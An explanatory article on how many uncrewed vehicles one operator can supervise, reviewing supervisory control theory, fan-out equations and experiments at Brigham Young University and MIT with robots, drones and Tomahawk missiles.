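# How many uncrewed systems can one operator supervise?

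## Basic ideas: supervising machines instead of steering them

Uncrewed systems are vehicles with nobody on board, such as aerial drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats. Almost all of them still depend on people, who steer them from a distance, watch through their cameras or tell them where to go next. In 2005 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense asked under what conditions a single pilot might control more than one aircraft at a time. Two years later, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed research on how one person could run several aircraft. At the time, each Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone of the US forces, needed a crew of two. The Pentagon is still working on the problem, and in November 2026 it announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, as Newsroom America's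 *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported.

Armed forces want each operator to supervise more machines because they run out of people before they run out of machines. If every drone needs its own pilot, a unit with 500 drones and 50 pilots can fly only 50 drones at once. Richard Drake writes in *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that most of the cheap drones in Ukraine are operated one-to-one, and that an operator of conventional remotely piloted weapons needs three to four weeks of training. Drake runs the British arm of Anduril, which develops autonomous military systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but people without one describe the same bottleneck. In September 2026 the US Army had enough small attack drones for every squad, but the training of soldiers to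 fly them lagged, according to the officer in charge, cited in Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. Ukraine faces a larger Russian army, and *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes replacing soldiers in direct combat as an existential need there. Fewer operators also cost less to train and pay, as Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues mention in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016).

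### From the stick to the task

The pilot of a first-person-view drone wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's nose camera, and constantly corrects its flight with two thumb sticks. If the pilot looks away for a few seconds, the drone drifts or crashes, so nobody can fly several drones well this way. If the drone has an autopilot and mission software, the same person can mark a rectangle on a map and order a search. The software divides the rectangle into lanes, holds the drone's height, corrects for wind and turns the drone at the end of each lane. The person can attend to something else for minutes and come back when the software flags a possible vehicle under the trees.

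Engineers call the second way of working supervisory control. A person sets goals, watches the machine and steps in when needed, while the machine's own automation does the steering. The idea goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and began with the problem of controlling machines far away. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so anyone steering a machine there from Earth sees the effect of each movement late, and has to move, wait and move again. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that laboratory experiments had shown by 1965 how badly this delay upsets remote steering, and that the problem soon appeared in space with the lunar probe Surveyor. The solution was to send the machine a goal and let a computer at the far end control the movements. This also helped where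 there was no delay but a machine had to react faster than a distant person could.

In 1978 Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank took up the same problem under water, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In a system then under development in Sheridan's laboratory, an operator taught a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. Otherwise, the arm stopped and handed control back. The operator pressed one button and did not have to judge when the nut had come free. Sheridan compared the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions and leaves the details to them. A manager can have several subordinates, and Sheridan pointed out that one command station could be used to supervise many robots.

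For one person to run several uncrewed aircraft, automation has to handle flight and routine navigation and leave the person mainly with the mission. Cummings and colleagues describe these tasks as three nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next handles navigation, which means following a route, arriving on time and staying out of forbidden areas. The outermost is the mission itself, where someone interprets the sensor pictures and decides what to do about them. Checks on the aircraft's own health run alongside all three. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, because an aircraft that has stalled cannot follow a route or watch a road. An operator flying by hand must therefore put flying first, which leaves little attention for the rest. Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, a larger US drone, to operators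 who got these priorities wrong.

### What the operator does

Sheridan broke the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps. In the search example, the operator first plans by working out which area matters, how long the battery lasts and where the drone must not go. Then the operator tasks the drone by entering the area and the limits. While the drone flies, the operator monitors it and makes small adjustments. If something goes wrong, or the drone finds something, the operator intervenes, perhaps by ordering it to circle or by taking direct control. Afterwards the operator learns from the flight to plan the next one better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat within seconds or minutes, but the operator may not apply the lessons of a flight until the next day.

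Sheridan's later account in *Automation* adds a sixth step, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis can take a lot of an operator's time. A drone that stops reporting may have flown behind a hill, run into jamming or been shot down, and the right response differs in each case. An operator with six drones also has six of these cycles running at different stages, so one drone may need a new plan while a second has just found something and a third has gone silent.

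### Workload and situation awareness

Two ideas from psychology describe what limits the operator. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. Situation awareness, in the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition, means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator may see that a drone's battery is at 30 per cent, understand that a headwind makes this barely enough for the trip home, and foresee that the drone will not reach home unless it turns back within two minutes. An operator who only notices the battery level will not know to turn the drone back in time and will lose it.

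Researchers most often measure workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own performance and effort, and their frustration. The ratings are easy to collect, but they rely on memory, so a brief overload may not show up if the rest of the hour was calm. Two people may also give different ratings to the same workload. Heart and breathing sensors record continuously and don't rely on the operator's judgment, but they also respond to heat, movement, speech and fear, and they can't show which of six drones raised the operator's pulse. A third method gives the operator a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on, and treats slow or missed responses as a sign that the main task has used up the operator's spare capacity. However, the second task adds to the workload. It can also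 miss the kind of load that matters, since a person whose eyes are fully occupied may still respond promptly to a tone.

To measure situation awareness, experimenters can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask operators where each vehicle is and what it will do next. This tests knowledge directly, but it interrupts the work and is hardly possible in a real operation. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but the ratings mostly reflect confidence, because someone who has overlooked a threat does not know to give a lower score. Workload and awareness need separate measurements because one does not always indicate the other. An operator with almost nothing to do may report a very low workload and have little idea what the vehicles are doing.

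Span of control is the number of vehicles that one operator supervises at an acceptable level of performance. The definition leaves open who decides what is acceptable. A survey team might tolerate losing one drone in twenty flights, a rate no one would accept over a city.

### Consent and exception

The number also depends on how the operator and the automation share decisions. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator objects in time.

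Consent keeps a person involved in every decision, and for that reason it becomes expensive as vehicles are added. Take ten drones, each of which proposes an action every five minutes. The operator then gets a proposal every 30 seconds on average. If each takes 20 seconds to check, two thirds of the operator's time is gone. With fifteen drones a proposal arrives every 20 seconds and no time remains. In practice things go wrong earlier, since proposals do not arrive at even intervals and a vehicle whose proposal comes at a bad moment has to wait. (Fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one operator can keep usefully busy, rests on arithmetic of this sort.)

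Management by exception removes the queue, because the operator has to act only to stop something. Cummings and colleagues think it can suit an emergency such as shutting down a reactor close to its limits, where time is short and the risk high. They consider it dangerous in military command, where information is uncertain and people act with intent, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. When an operator is overloaded, vehicles managed by consent stand idle until the operator catches up, while vehicles managed by exception go ahead. Nobody watching from outside can then tell whether the operator agreed or never looked.

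A single system can use both modes. In the kind of control Drake advocates, software manages routes and keeps the vehicles out of each other's way without the operator's approval, while the operator authorises each engagement. This reserves the operator's attention for decisions that cannot be undone, but one person may be able to handle far fewer vehicles when many of them find targets at the same time.

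### Independent vehicles, teams and swarms

People use "one operator, many drones" for three different arrangements. In the simplest, the vehicles operate independently and the operator attends to them in turn. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit with heavy bomber drones, assigns up to five bombers to one pilot. Software flies the long approach, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Each additional bomber adds a few minutes of work, and the bombers have to arrive one after another, because two that reach their targets together would need the pilot at the same time.

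A team follows a shared plan. Drake gives the example of a package in which one drone finds a target, another confirms it, a third strikes and a fourth jams or acts as a decoy. Some designs call such a ready-made, adjustable plan a play. The operator gives one order for the whole package, so the effort of commanding grows more with the number of plans than with the number of vehicles. But the drones depend on each other, so if the confirming drone fails, the strike has to wait until a person or planning software repairs the plan.

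In a swarm, the robots coordinate among themselves and the operator commands the group, so adding a robot does not necessarily mean giving another command. The company Swarmer says that with its software, a soldier sets the basic parameters of a mission, and the drones exchange data and work out the details as a group (Defense One, 2025). But the operator may no longer be able to explain why a particular drone turned left, which makes a wrong turn harder to notice.

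People use the word "swarm" for all three arrangements. Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), argues that most of what is called a swarm today is one operator running several platforms, and that forces in Ukraine have not used collectively intelligent swarms on any meaningful scale. He adds that some popular images of Chinese drone swarms come from light shows, which are fully programmed in advance. The three arrangements differ in what happens when an enemy shoots down one drone. If the vehicles are independent, the operator loses that drone's share of the work. If they are a team, their shared plan is missing a part. If they are a swarm, the remaining drones redistribute the work without waiting for an order.

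### What a ratio has to state

Tollast compares a 2007 prediction that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect automation, with the 100 drones that one person can control today. Technology has improved since 2007, but the two numbers alone don't show how much of the twentyfold difference comes from better machines and how much from a change in what "control" means. Cummings and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing studies, because researchers had meant different things by control and had used different levels of automation. A ratio of operators to vehicles becomes informative once it is reported with the task, the autonomy of the vehicles, the consequences of an error and the help that the operator gets from others.

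The task comes first because a person can supervise many more aircraft than they can control. In their studies, Porat and colleagues use "supervising" to mean checking an aircraft's health and status, and "controlling" to mean managing its mission and camera. In a civilian example, a pilot at the company Flytrex supervises up to ten delivery drones over Dallas at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. He acts as a safety net rather than flying the drones, and recalls bringing one back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. We cannot infer from this example how well he could search ten video feeds for hidden vehicles.

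The number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends on the conditions in which their autonomy works. The Flytrex drones fly within a three-mile radius and share their positions with competitors' drones over a common traffic network, so the pilot does not have to keep every pair of aircraft apart himself. If the software needs a steady radio link, one operator may be able to supervise ten vehicles on a test range, but under jamming all ten may need attention at once.

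The more serious the consequences of an error, the more time an operator should spend on each decision. A delivery pilot can recall a drone on a hunch, because a mistake only delays an order, but an operator who approves a strike on the wrong vehicle cannot undo it. If a careful check takes two minutes and a quick glance takes five seconds, the same person can supervise far fewer of the same machines when each decision needs a careful check.

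The work of people other than the operator is the easiest to overlook. Tollast points out that drivers, communications specialists, engineers, electronic warfare specialists and people who assemble the bombs support each drone operator in Ukraine. For older, larger drones, Drake puts the total at up to 150 to 200 people per aircraft in sustained operations, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. Span of control leaves out this help, but the crew ratio, which is the number of people or crews needed for each aircraft or continuous patrol, can include it. A force that moves from one aircraft per operator to four therefore does not cut its total staff to a quarter, and it may not cut staff at all if it gives video analysis to a separate team.

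Some researchers doubt that a higher ratio is a sensible goal. According to Porat and colleagues, Peter Hancock and colleagues granted that a person may manage several aircraft but called this a case of "what design can do, not what design should do". The engineer John Senders replied that one person can usefully handle more than one machine if the displays and controls are good enough, though he too thought the ratio irrelevant if the whole team is treated as a single flexible system. Porat and colleagues came to treat the ratio as a result of design rather than its goal, and turned to how several operators should divide several aircraft among themselves.

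## The fan-out experiments at Brigham Young University

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah looked for a way to calculate how many robots one person can run. They had search and rescue in mind, where robots comb a building for victims and a person helps them with whatever they cannot handle. The group cared about autonomy mainly because it lets one person attend to more robots, and they wanted to measure this effect for a given robot and set of controls.

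### The equation

The calculation starts from a robot whose effectiveness declines the longer it goes without attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich plot the robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it, and set a minimum acceptable level. The robot's neglect time (NT) is how long its effectiveness takes to fall below that minimum, and a robot with a long neglect time has high neglect tolerance. The interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore good performance.

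One full cycle lasts IT + NT, and the operator is busy with the robot for IT of it. The robot therefore takes up the share IT / (IT + NT) of the operator's attention. If one robot takes a sixth of it, six robots take all of it, so fan-out is this share turned upside down:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

Suppose a robot needs 20 seconds of help and then works alone for 100 seconds. It takes up 20 of every 120 seconds of the operator's time, so fan-out is 6. While it works alone, the operator can help five other robots for 20 seconds each and return just as it needs attention again.

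If the operator also spends 10 seconds at every change of robot recalling where the next one was and what it was doing, each interaction takes 30 seconds and fan-out drops to 130 / 30, or about 4.3. That figure is slightly too high, because the robot's performance keeps falling during those 10 seconds. To keep it above the minimum, the operator has to start switching back after 90 seconds. Each 120-second cycle then contains 30 seconds of work, so fan-out is 4, a third lower than it would be without the switching time.

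A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time, but changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but its operator would spend so long writing the orders that fan-out could fall. Fan-out can also rise without any benefit. If a robot stops whenever it meets an obstacle, halving its speed roughly doubles its neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person can then keep more robots moving, but the search may go no faster. Olsen and Goodrich therefore measure separately how well the team does the task.

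### Why Olsen and Wood measured activity time

Olsen and Stephen Bart Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004), beginning by measuring neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were much longer than the times for which people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that people redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, before it got there. They also gave robots short, easy goals because they often did not trust them to work their way around small obstacles. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how long a robot kept moving while its operator was still attending to it.

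Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Activity time differs from neglect time because a robot can be active while its operator watches every move. They relate the two by AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also working, and define fan-out as AT / IT. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so O is close to 1, but its neglect time is close to zero. Its activity time therefore about equals its interaction time, and fan-out comes to about 1, meaning that a driver can handle only one car. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so O is zero, but it may run for months after a day of setup.

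The two versions of the equation agree if the robot works throughout the interaction. If the robot in the example stands still while the operator attends to it, its activity time is 100 seconds, and AT / IT gives 5 instead of 6. The operator still looks after six robots, but one of them is always standing still.

Activity time is easy to record, but it depends on both the robot's ability and the operator's habits. A short activity time can mean that the robot soon got stuck or that the operator did not trust it.

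### Races through a maze

Most of an interaction happens in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly. They gave people 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and measured fan-out as the average number active across repeated samples. They then divided activity time by fan-out to get what they called interaction effort, a stand-in for interaction time. If the equation holds, interaction effort should depend on the controls and not on the robots, and a more capable robot should increase activity time and fan-out in the same proportion.

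The robots had to touch ten targets in a maze, each part of which stayed dark until a robot visited it. The operator directed each robot by dragging its goal marker. A "simple" robot drove straight towards its marker and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot glanced off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. A "plan" robot detected all obstacles within a certain radius and computed the shortest way around them. Some of the first paid participants did not try very hard, so Olsen and Wood switched to races, with eight people in a room, identical mazes and cash prizes. They ran eight races, which gave 64 runs, and then repeated the competition with fewer obstacles.

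| Robot | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In the denser maze, activity time rose 3.3-fold from the simple to the planning robot and fan-out rose 3.5-fold, so interaction effort hardly changed. The differences in effort between robot types were not statistically significant in either maze. This supports the equation, though a test with eight people per competition could easily miss a moderate difference in effort, such as the one between 2.69 and 3.38. With the same controls, people kept about five planning robots going in one maze and nine in the other.

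The interface also affected fan-out. When Olsen and Wood halved the screen resolution in each direction, people had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 per cent, depending on the robot, and fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

A test with different speeds exposed a weakness in the equation. Bounce robots at the lowest speed had a fan-out of 4.44 and an interaction effort of 3.51. At five times that speed, fan-out fell to 1.62, as expected, but interaction effort also fell, to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed the drop in effort to reduced monitoring and switching. An operator with fewer active robots spends less time deciding which of them needs help and recalling what it was doing. Interaction time therefore grows with the size of the team, while the simple formula treats it as fixed. A large fan-out calculated from interaction time measured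 with only one or two robots will be too high.

The task can also limit how many robots one person can supervise. In early runs all the robots started in one corner, where they crowded each other, and people concentrated on the robots in front instead of bringing up the rest. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, and they avoided it by spreading the robots along the edge of the maze. Their robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

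### Measuring how fast a neglected robot gets worse

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured two curves for each combination of robot and controls, to estimate fan-out without running large teams. The first, neglect impact, is the fall in performance after the operator turns away. The second, interface efficiency, is the recovery once the operator turns back, including the delay before performance starts to improve. They defined performance at any moment as the robot's progress towards its goal, divided by the progress it would make at top speed along the shortest route.

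Forty students drove simulated robots through mazes. To control how long a robot was neglected, the researchers had the software lock it for a set time after a student finished with it. Meanwhile, the student ran a second robot or solved two-digit sums. Some students steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. Others told the robot what to do at the next junction, or laid out a series of waypoints for it to follow. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot given waypoints was still expected to work at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while robots controlled in the other two ways were expected to be at or near zero.

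The comparison was less clear with a real robot, a Pioneer II fitted with a camera, laser and sonar. Eight students drove it through a condemned building and played Tetris in between. Junction-by-junction commands reached higher performance than waypoints, though their performance still decayed faster. Waypoints lost some of the lead they had held in simulation because the real robot did not know its own position precisely, so a waypoint on the map did not always match the right spot in the building. The simulation had not included this error.

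The curves also show that a robot's neglect time depends on the performance the operator requires. A higher standard means the operator has to return sooner, which shortens the neglect time and lowers the robot's fan-out. The curves are based on the assumption that neglect does harm, but in swarms, waiting before the next command sometimes helps, an effect called neglect benevolence.

For a team with different kinds of robots, Crandall and colleagues replaced the single ratio with a feasibility test. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. For example, a robot that can work alone for only 30 seconds cannot join five that need 20 seconds of help each, even if those five could then work alone for hours.

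The researchers tested the method by predicting how long new teams would take to finish a task. The curves came from 13 people, and 24 others each managed three simulated robots that had to collect nine goals. Some robots took junction-by-junction commands, and others explored a region of interest on their own. In simple mazes, the predicted and actual completion times were close. In complex mazes, teams with two or three of the less autonomous robots finished much faster than predicted.

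The operators' strategy violated the assumption that the robots were independent. Because any robot could collect any goal, the operators parked the robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. Despite these errors, the method ranked the combinations in almost exactly the right order. A designer choosing between two interfaces could rely on this ranking more safely than on the absolute numbers, especially for teams much larger than the three robots tested.

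### When several robots need help at once

The equation works with averages. In the example, each robot asks for help exactly when the operator is free, but real robots get stuck at irregular times, and two may need help together. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, raised this objection at Carnegie Mellon University and asked in what order the operator should then help them. (The MIT research in the next section adds the resulting wait times to the equation.)

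Suppose two robots stop at once, one needing 10 minutes of help and the other 5. If the operator takes the longer job first, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, a total of 25. Taking the shorter job first reduces this to 5 and 15 minutes, a total of 20. The choice is harder when the second robot stops after the operator has begun on the first, because Mau and Dolan assume that an interrupted job must restart from the beginning. Under their rule for two robots, the operator should interrupt only if the current job is longer than the new one by more than twice the time between the two calls. Two minutes into a 10-minute job, the operator should therefore switch to a new 5-minute job but not to a 7-minute one. They extended the rule to larger teams, and in their simulations it reduced downtime compared with existing scheduling methods.

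In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan (2007) later simulated robots surveying an area. The robots covered ground much faster with Mau and Dolan's scheduling than with first come, first served, and the largest team one person could manage was always at least as large as fan-out. Mau (2007) concludes in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* that fan-out, supposedly an upper bound on team size, is really a lower bound whenever the times vary or the robots differ.

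This can happen even though irregular calls should make the operator's work harder, as a calculation with the earlier example shows. If the averages stay at 20 and 100 seconds but the actual times vary at random, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory, an operator with six robots is idle about 19 per cent of the time, because all six are running. At other moments several are waiting. On average about four robots run on their own, compared with five when the times are fixed. A seventh robot fills some of the operator's idle time and raises the average to about 4.4. The larger team gets more done, but each robot works less and waits longer. Whether the seventh robot is worth adding depends on the effect of waiting, since a stationary survey robot loses only a little time but a circling aircraft burns fuel.

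All this assumes that the operator picks the right robot each time. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, examined how people actually choose. Sixteen participants ran two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. They had eight minutes, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Average scores were highest with four to six robots. Participants given eight could have left two outside and scored as well as with six, but only three used fewer than eight. Most sent too many in and then spent the last minute hurrying them out, often without objects.

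An operator with too many robots can thus do worse than one with fewer, although a perfect scheduler would ignore the extra robots. In a second study, software helped people choose which robot to attend to next. The researchers concluded that such software should guide operators but leave room for their own judgment, because small changes in a situation can make its model wrong.

### A second operator and spare time

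An operator working at full fan-out returns to each robot just as its performance falls to the acceptable minimum. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo asked whether a team does better if its operators have time to spare. Forty-eight people, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs, used six robots to clear simulated bombs from five buildings. In a harder version, they also had eight robots that swept for mines outdoors.

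People in pairs kept over 35 per cent fewer robots busy per person than people working alone (2.19 against 3.47 in the bomb task). In the harder version, people in pairs also answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental work and time pressure. Whetten and colleagues write that performance did not decline, but by their own numbers the second person added little to the result. A pair found about 7.1 bombs on average and a single operator found 5. With mines, a pair found 30.5 and a single operator 28.

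Whetten and colleagues attribute much of this to the task. With six robots in five buildings, there was little that another operator could speed up. Most mines lay near the entrances, and after those were found, the rest were harder to find and mattered less. The way pairs divided the work also made a difference. The more one partner concentrated on the mine-sweeping robots, the more mines the pair found, with a correlation of 0.89. On average, the more active mine hunter in each pair found 26 mines and the partner about 4.

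The task gave the pairs no use for their spare time, so the researchers studied the value of spare time in a simulation. A robot's performance rose steadily while an operator attended to it and fell steadily afterwards, so an operator with time to spare could return early and raise performance well above the minimum. In this model, a team did best when its operator left half of the available capacity unused. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent for coordination.

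Whetten and colleagues say that the figure of one half depends on the model's settings. The benefit also depends on robots that keep improving with extra attention. A robot that does its job perfectly until it gets stuck would gain little from an early visit. The comparison leaves out the second operator's wages. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the maximum fan-out is the best team size, even when judged only by the work done.

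### The operator's estimate of the robot

In 2025 Goodrich returned to the problem with researchers at the University of West Florida. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) takes up the difficulty that Olsen and Wood had seen on their videotapes. Neglect time depends both on how long the robot can manage alone and on how long the operator thinks it can, and the usual models combine the two in one number. The new model replaces neglect time with two separate quantities. The robot's real ability sets the potential fan-out, which is an upper bound. The further the operator's estimate is from the robot's real ability, the further the achieved fan-out falls below this bound.

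The robot in the worked example can run alone for 100 seconds, so its potential fan-out is 6. A nervous operator who trusts it for only 40 seconds has time for just three robots. An overconfident operator might run six robots and leave each one alone for 200 seconds. Each robot then sits idle for the second half of that time, so this operator also has only about three robots working on average. A better robot would not necessarily help either operator, because the nervous one needs grounds for trusting it and the overconfident one needs a warning when it stops.

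Perkins and colleagues tested the model against the two most common versions of the fan-out equation. Both older versions overestimated what people achieved, and the new model came closer. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the gain in accuracy in a different test environment, where the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interaction with them all added uncertainty. After a correction for measurement error, the new model's predictions stayed within the upper bound, while the older models had no such bound. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports a significant improvement over the older models across three successive experiments.

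This result is compatible with Carnegie Mellon's, although Mau and Dolan treat fan-out as a lower bound and Perkins and colleagues found it too high. The Carnegie Mellon simulations concerned how many robots can belong to a team and left out human misjudgment, while the newer experiments compared the equation with what people achieved. In the example with random times, a seventh robot was worth adding although fewer than five were running on their own at any moment. A team can therefore be larger than fan-out while the number of robots doing useful work stays below it.

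All the older models also assume that the operator deals with one robot at a time. Perkins extends the new model to cover commands to a whole group, which large teams require. As the team grows, the operator sees less of what each robot is doing and has less power to direct it, and the model can estimate both losses.

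## Experiments at MIT with missiles and multiple aircraft

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who later led the Humans and Automation Laboratory at MIT, wanted to find out how many vehicles one operator could supervise in military tasks. Earlier research at Brigham Young University had measured how people run robots in mazes. Cummings and her colleagues gave people simulated missions, increased the number of vehicles or the pace of events, and looked for the point at which performance fell. They then tried to turn the results into formulas so that designers of new systems would not have to repeat the experiments for every team size.

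### Redirecting missiles in flight

The programme began with the Tomahawk cruise missile. Operators could not redirect older versions after launch, but they could give the Navy's new Tactical Tomahawk a new target in flight. Someone therefore had to monitor the missiles and decide which to redirect. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel do this job in a simulation, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles to supervise.

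Each operator had two screens. One showed missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other showed which missiles could still change target and the options for each. When an urgent target appeared, the operator had to pick a missile for it, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors, and the missile then flew there by itself.

Operators could manage 12 missiles, but with 16 they did significantly worse on three measures of performance. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The missile experiment also supported a rule of thumb that performance drops markedly once people spend more than about 70 per cent of their time on tasks. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies share this threshold.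 Six robots that each need 20 seconds of help in every 120 keep an operator busy all the time. Under the 70 per cent rule, the same operator should supervise only four.

During the missions, a simulated superior used a chat window like those on Navy ships to ask questions, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The experimenters used the speed of the answers to measure spare capacity and their correctness to measure situation awareness. Cummings reports in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that many people answered all their messages before turning to an urgent target, although the experimenters had repeatedly told everyone that chat was the least important task. Operators who were still answering ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to have lower overall scores, with a modest correlation of −0.29. Cummings calls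 this analysis exploratory, and it does not show whether chat hurt their performance or whether people who were struggling with the missiles turned to the easier task.

In this early account, situation awareness did not differ significantly between levels of workload. Cummings suspected that the questions asked through the chat window were not sensitive enough to detect a difference, or that chat itself had reduced some people's awareness. The final analysis, however, found a significant loss of awareness with 16 missiles.

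### Why a missile takes less supervision

A Tomahawk missile flies one way, fast, along a planned route. It has little time or fuel to spare, so an operator can do little of use except choose its target. A strike aircraft can also circle, avoid a new threat, attack a second target, check the damage and fly home. Someone has to choose among these options and may need to revise the choice several times in one flight.

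The review *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares the largest numbers of vehicles that people handled effectively in simulations. In every aircraft and missile study, software kept the vehicles in stable flight, but the studies differed in how much of the navigation and the mission the operator handled.

| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most per operator |
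|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone without aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Software, by consent | Operator | 2 |
| Drones in two studies of automation levels | Software, by consent or exception | Software, by consent | 4 |
| Strike aircraft at MIT | Software, by consent | Software offers options or asks consent | 5 |
| Search munitions | Software alone | Software, by consent or exception | 8 |
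| Air traffic control | Software, by exception | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Software alone | Software, by consent | 12 |

The estimates cluster at four or five vehicles per operator when operators still have to approve routes, and reach 8 to 12 only where software navigates alone or leaves the operator a veto. The trend is plausible, but the individual figures are rough. Cummings and her colleagues estimated the levels of automation afterwards, from studies with other purposes, and most of those studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. Some figures also reflect the design of the experiment, since a study that tests at most four drones cannot show whether an operator could handle five. The figure for search munitions is based on the assumption that the weapons could detect targets and divide the work among themselves, which no operational weapon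 could do at the time.

### Four strike aircraft and four kinds of help

MIT's experiment with aircraft shows how much depends on the help the operator gets. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe a simulated attack on enemy air defences by four identical drones. Each target had to be attacked within a time window, because in a real strike friendly troops might be in the area at other times. The drones took off with a complete plan and flew themselves. The operator had to change the plan when a threat appeared, a drone broke down or headquarters added or cancelled a task. The operator could also request a later time window, and earlier requests were more likely to be granted.

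The researchers compared four versions of the display that helped with the schedule:

- The manual version was a table of arrival times and time windows, with the next action due for each drone. The operator armed and fired every weapon.
- The passive version put the same information on a coloured timeline, which made clashes between drones easier to see.
- The active version also highlighted periods in which several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested a remedy, such as asking to delay a strike.
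- The super-active version had the plain timeline, but the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This is management by exception.

Twelve people took part, three for each version. They were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. After up to two hours of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

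In the calmer session, the version people used made no significant difference to their scores. In the busier one, people with the active version did significantly worse than everyone else, although its designers had meant it to relieve them. Warnings about the next five minutes were very likely to come true, while those about 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable, but operators under pressure treated both as equally certain. They kept requesting delays to prevent problems that might never happen, and a delay that resolved one clash could create another later. Meanwhile, drones that needed immediate help did not get it.

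In earlier experiments, also with up to four drones, other researchers had found that management by consent worked better than manual control. But the active version, which came closest to consent, did worst. A label such as "consent" is therefore a poor guide to how many vehicles someone can handle, because a change as small as highlighting future clashes can matter more.

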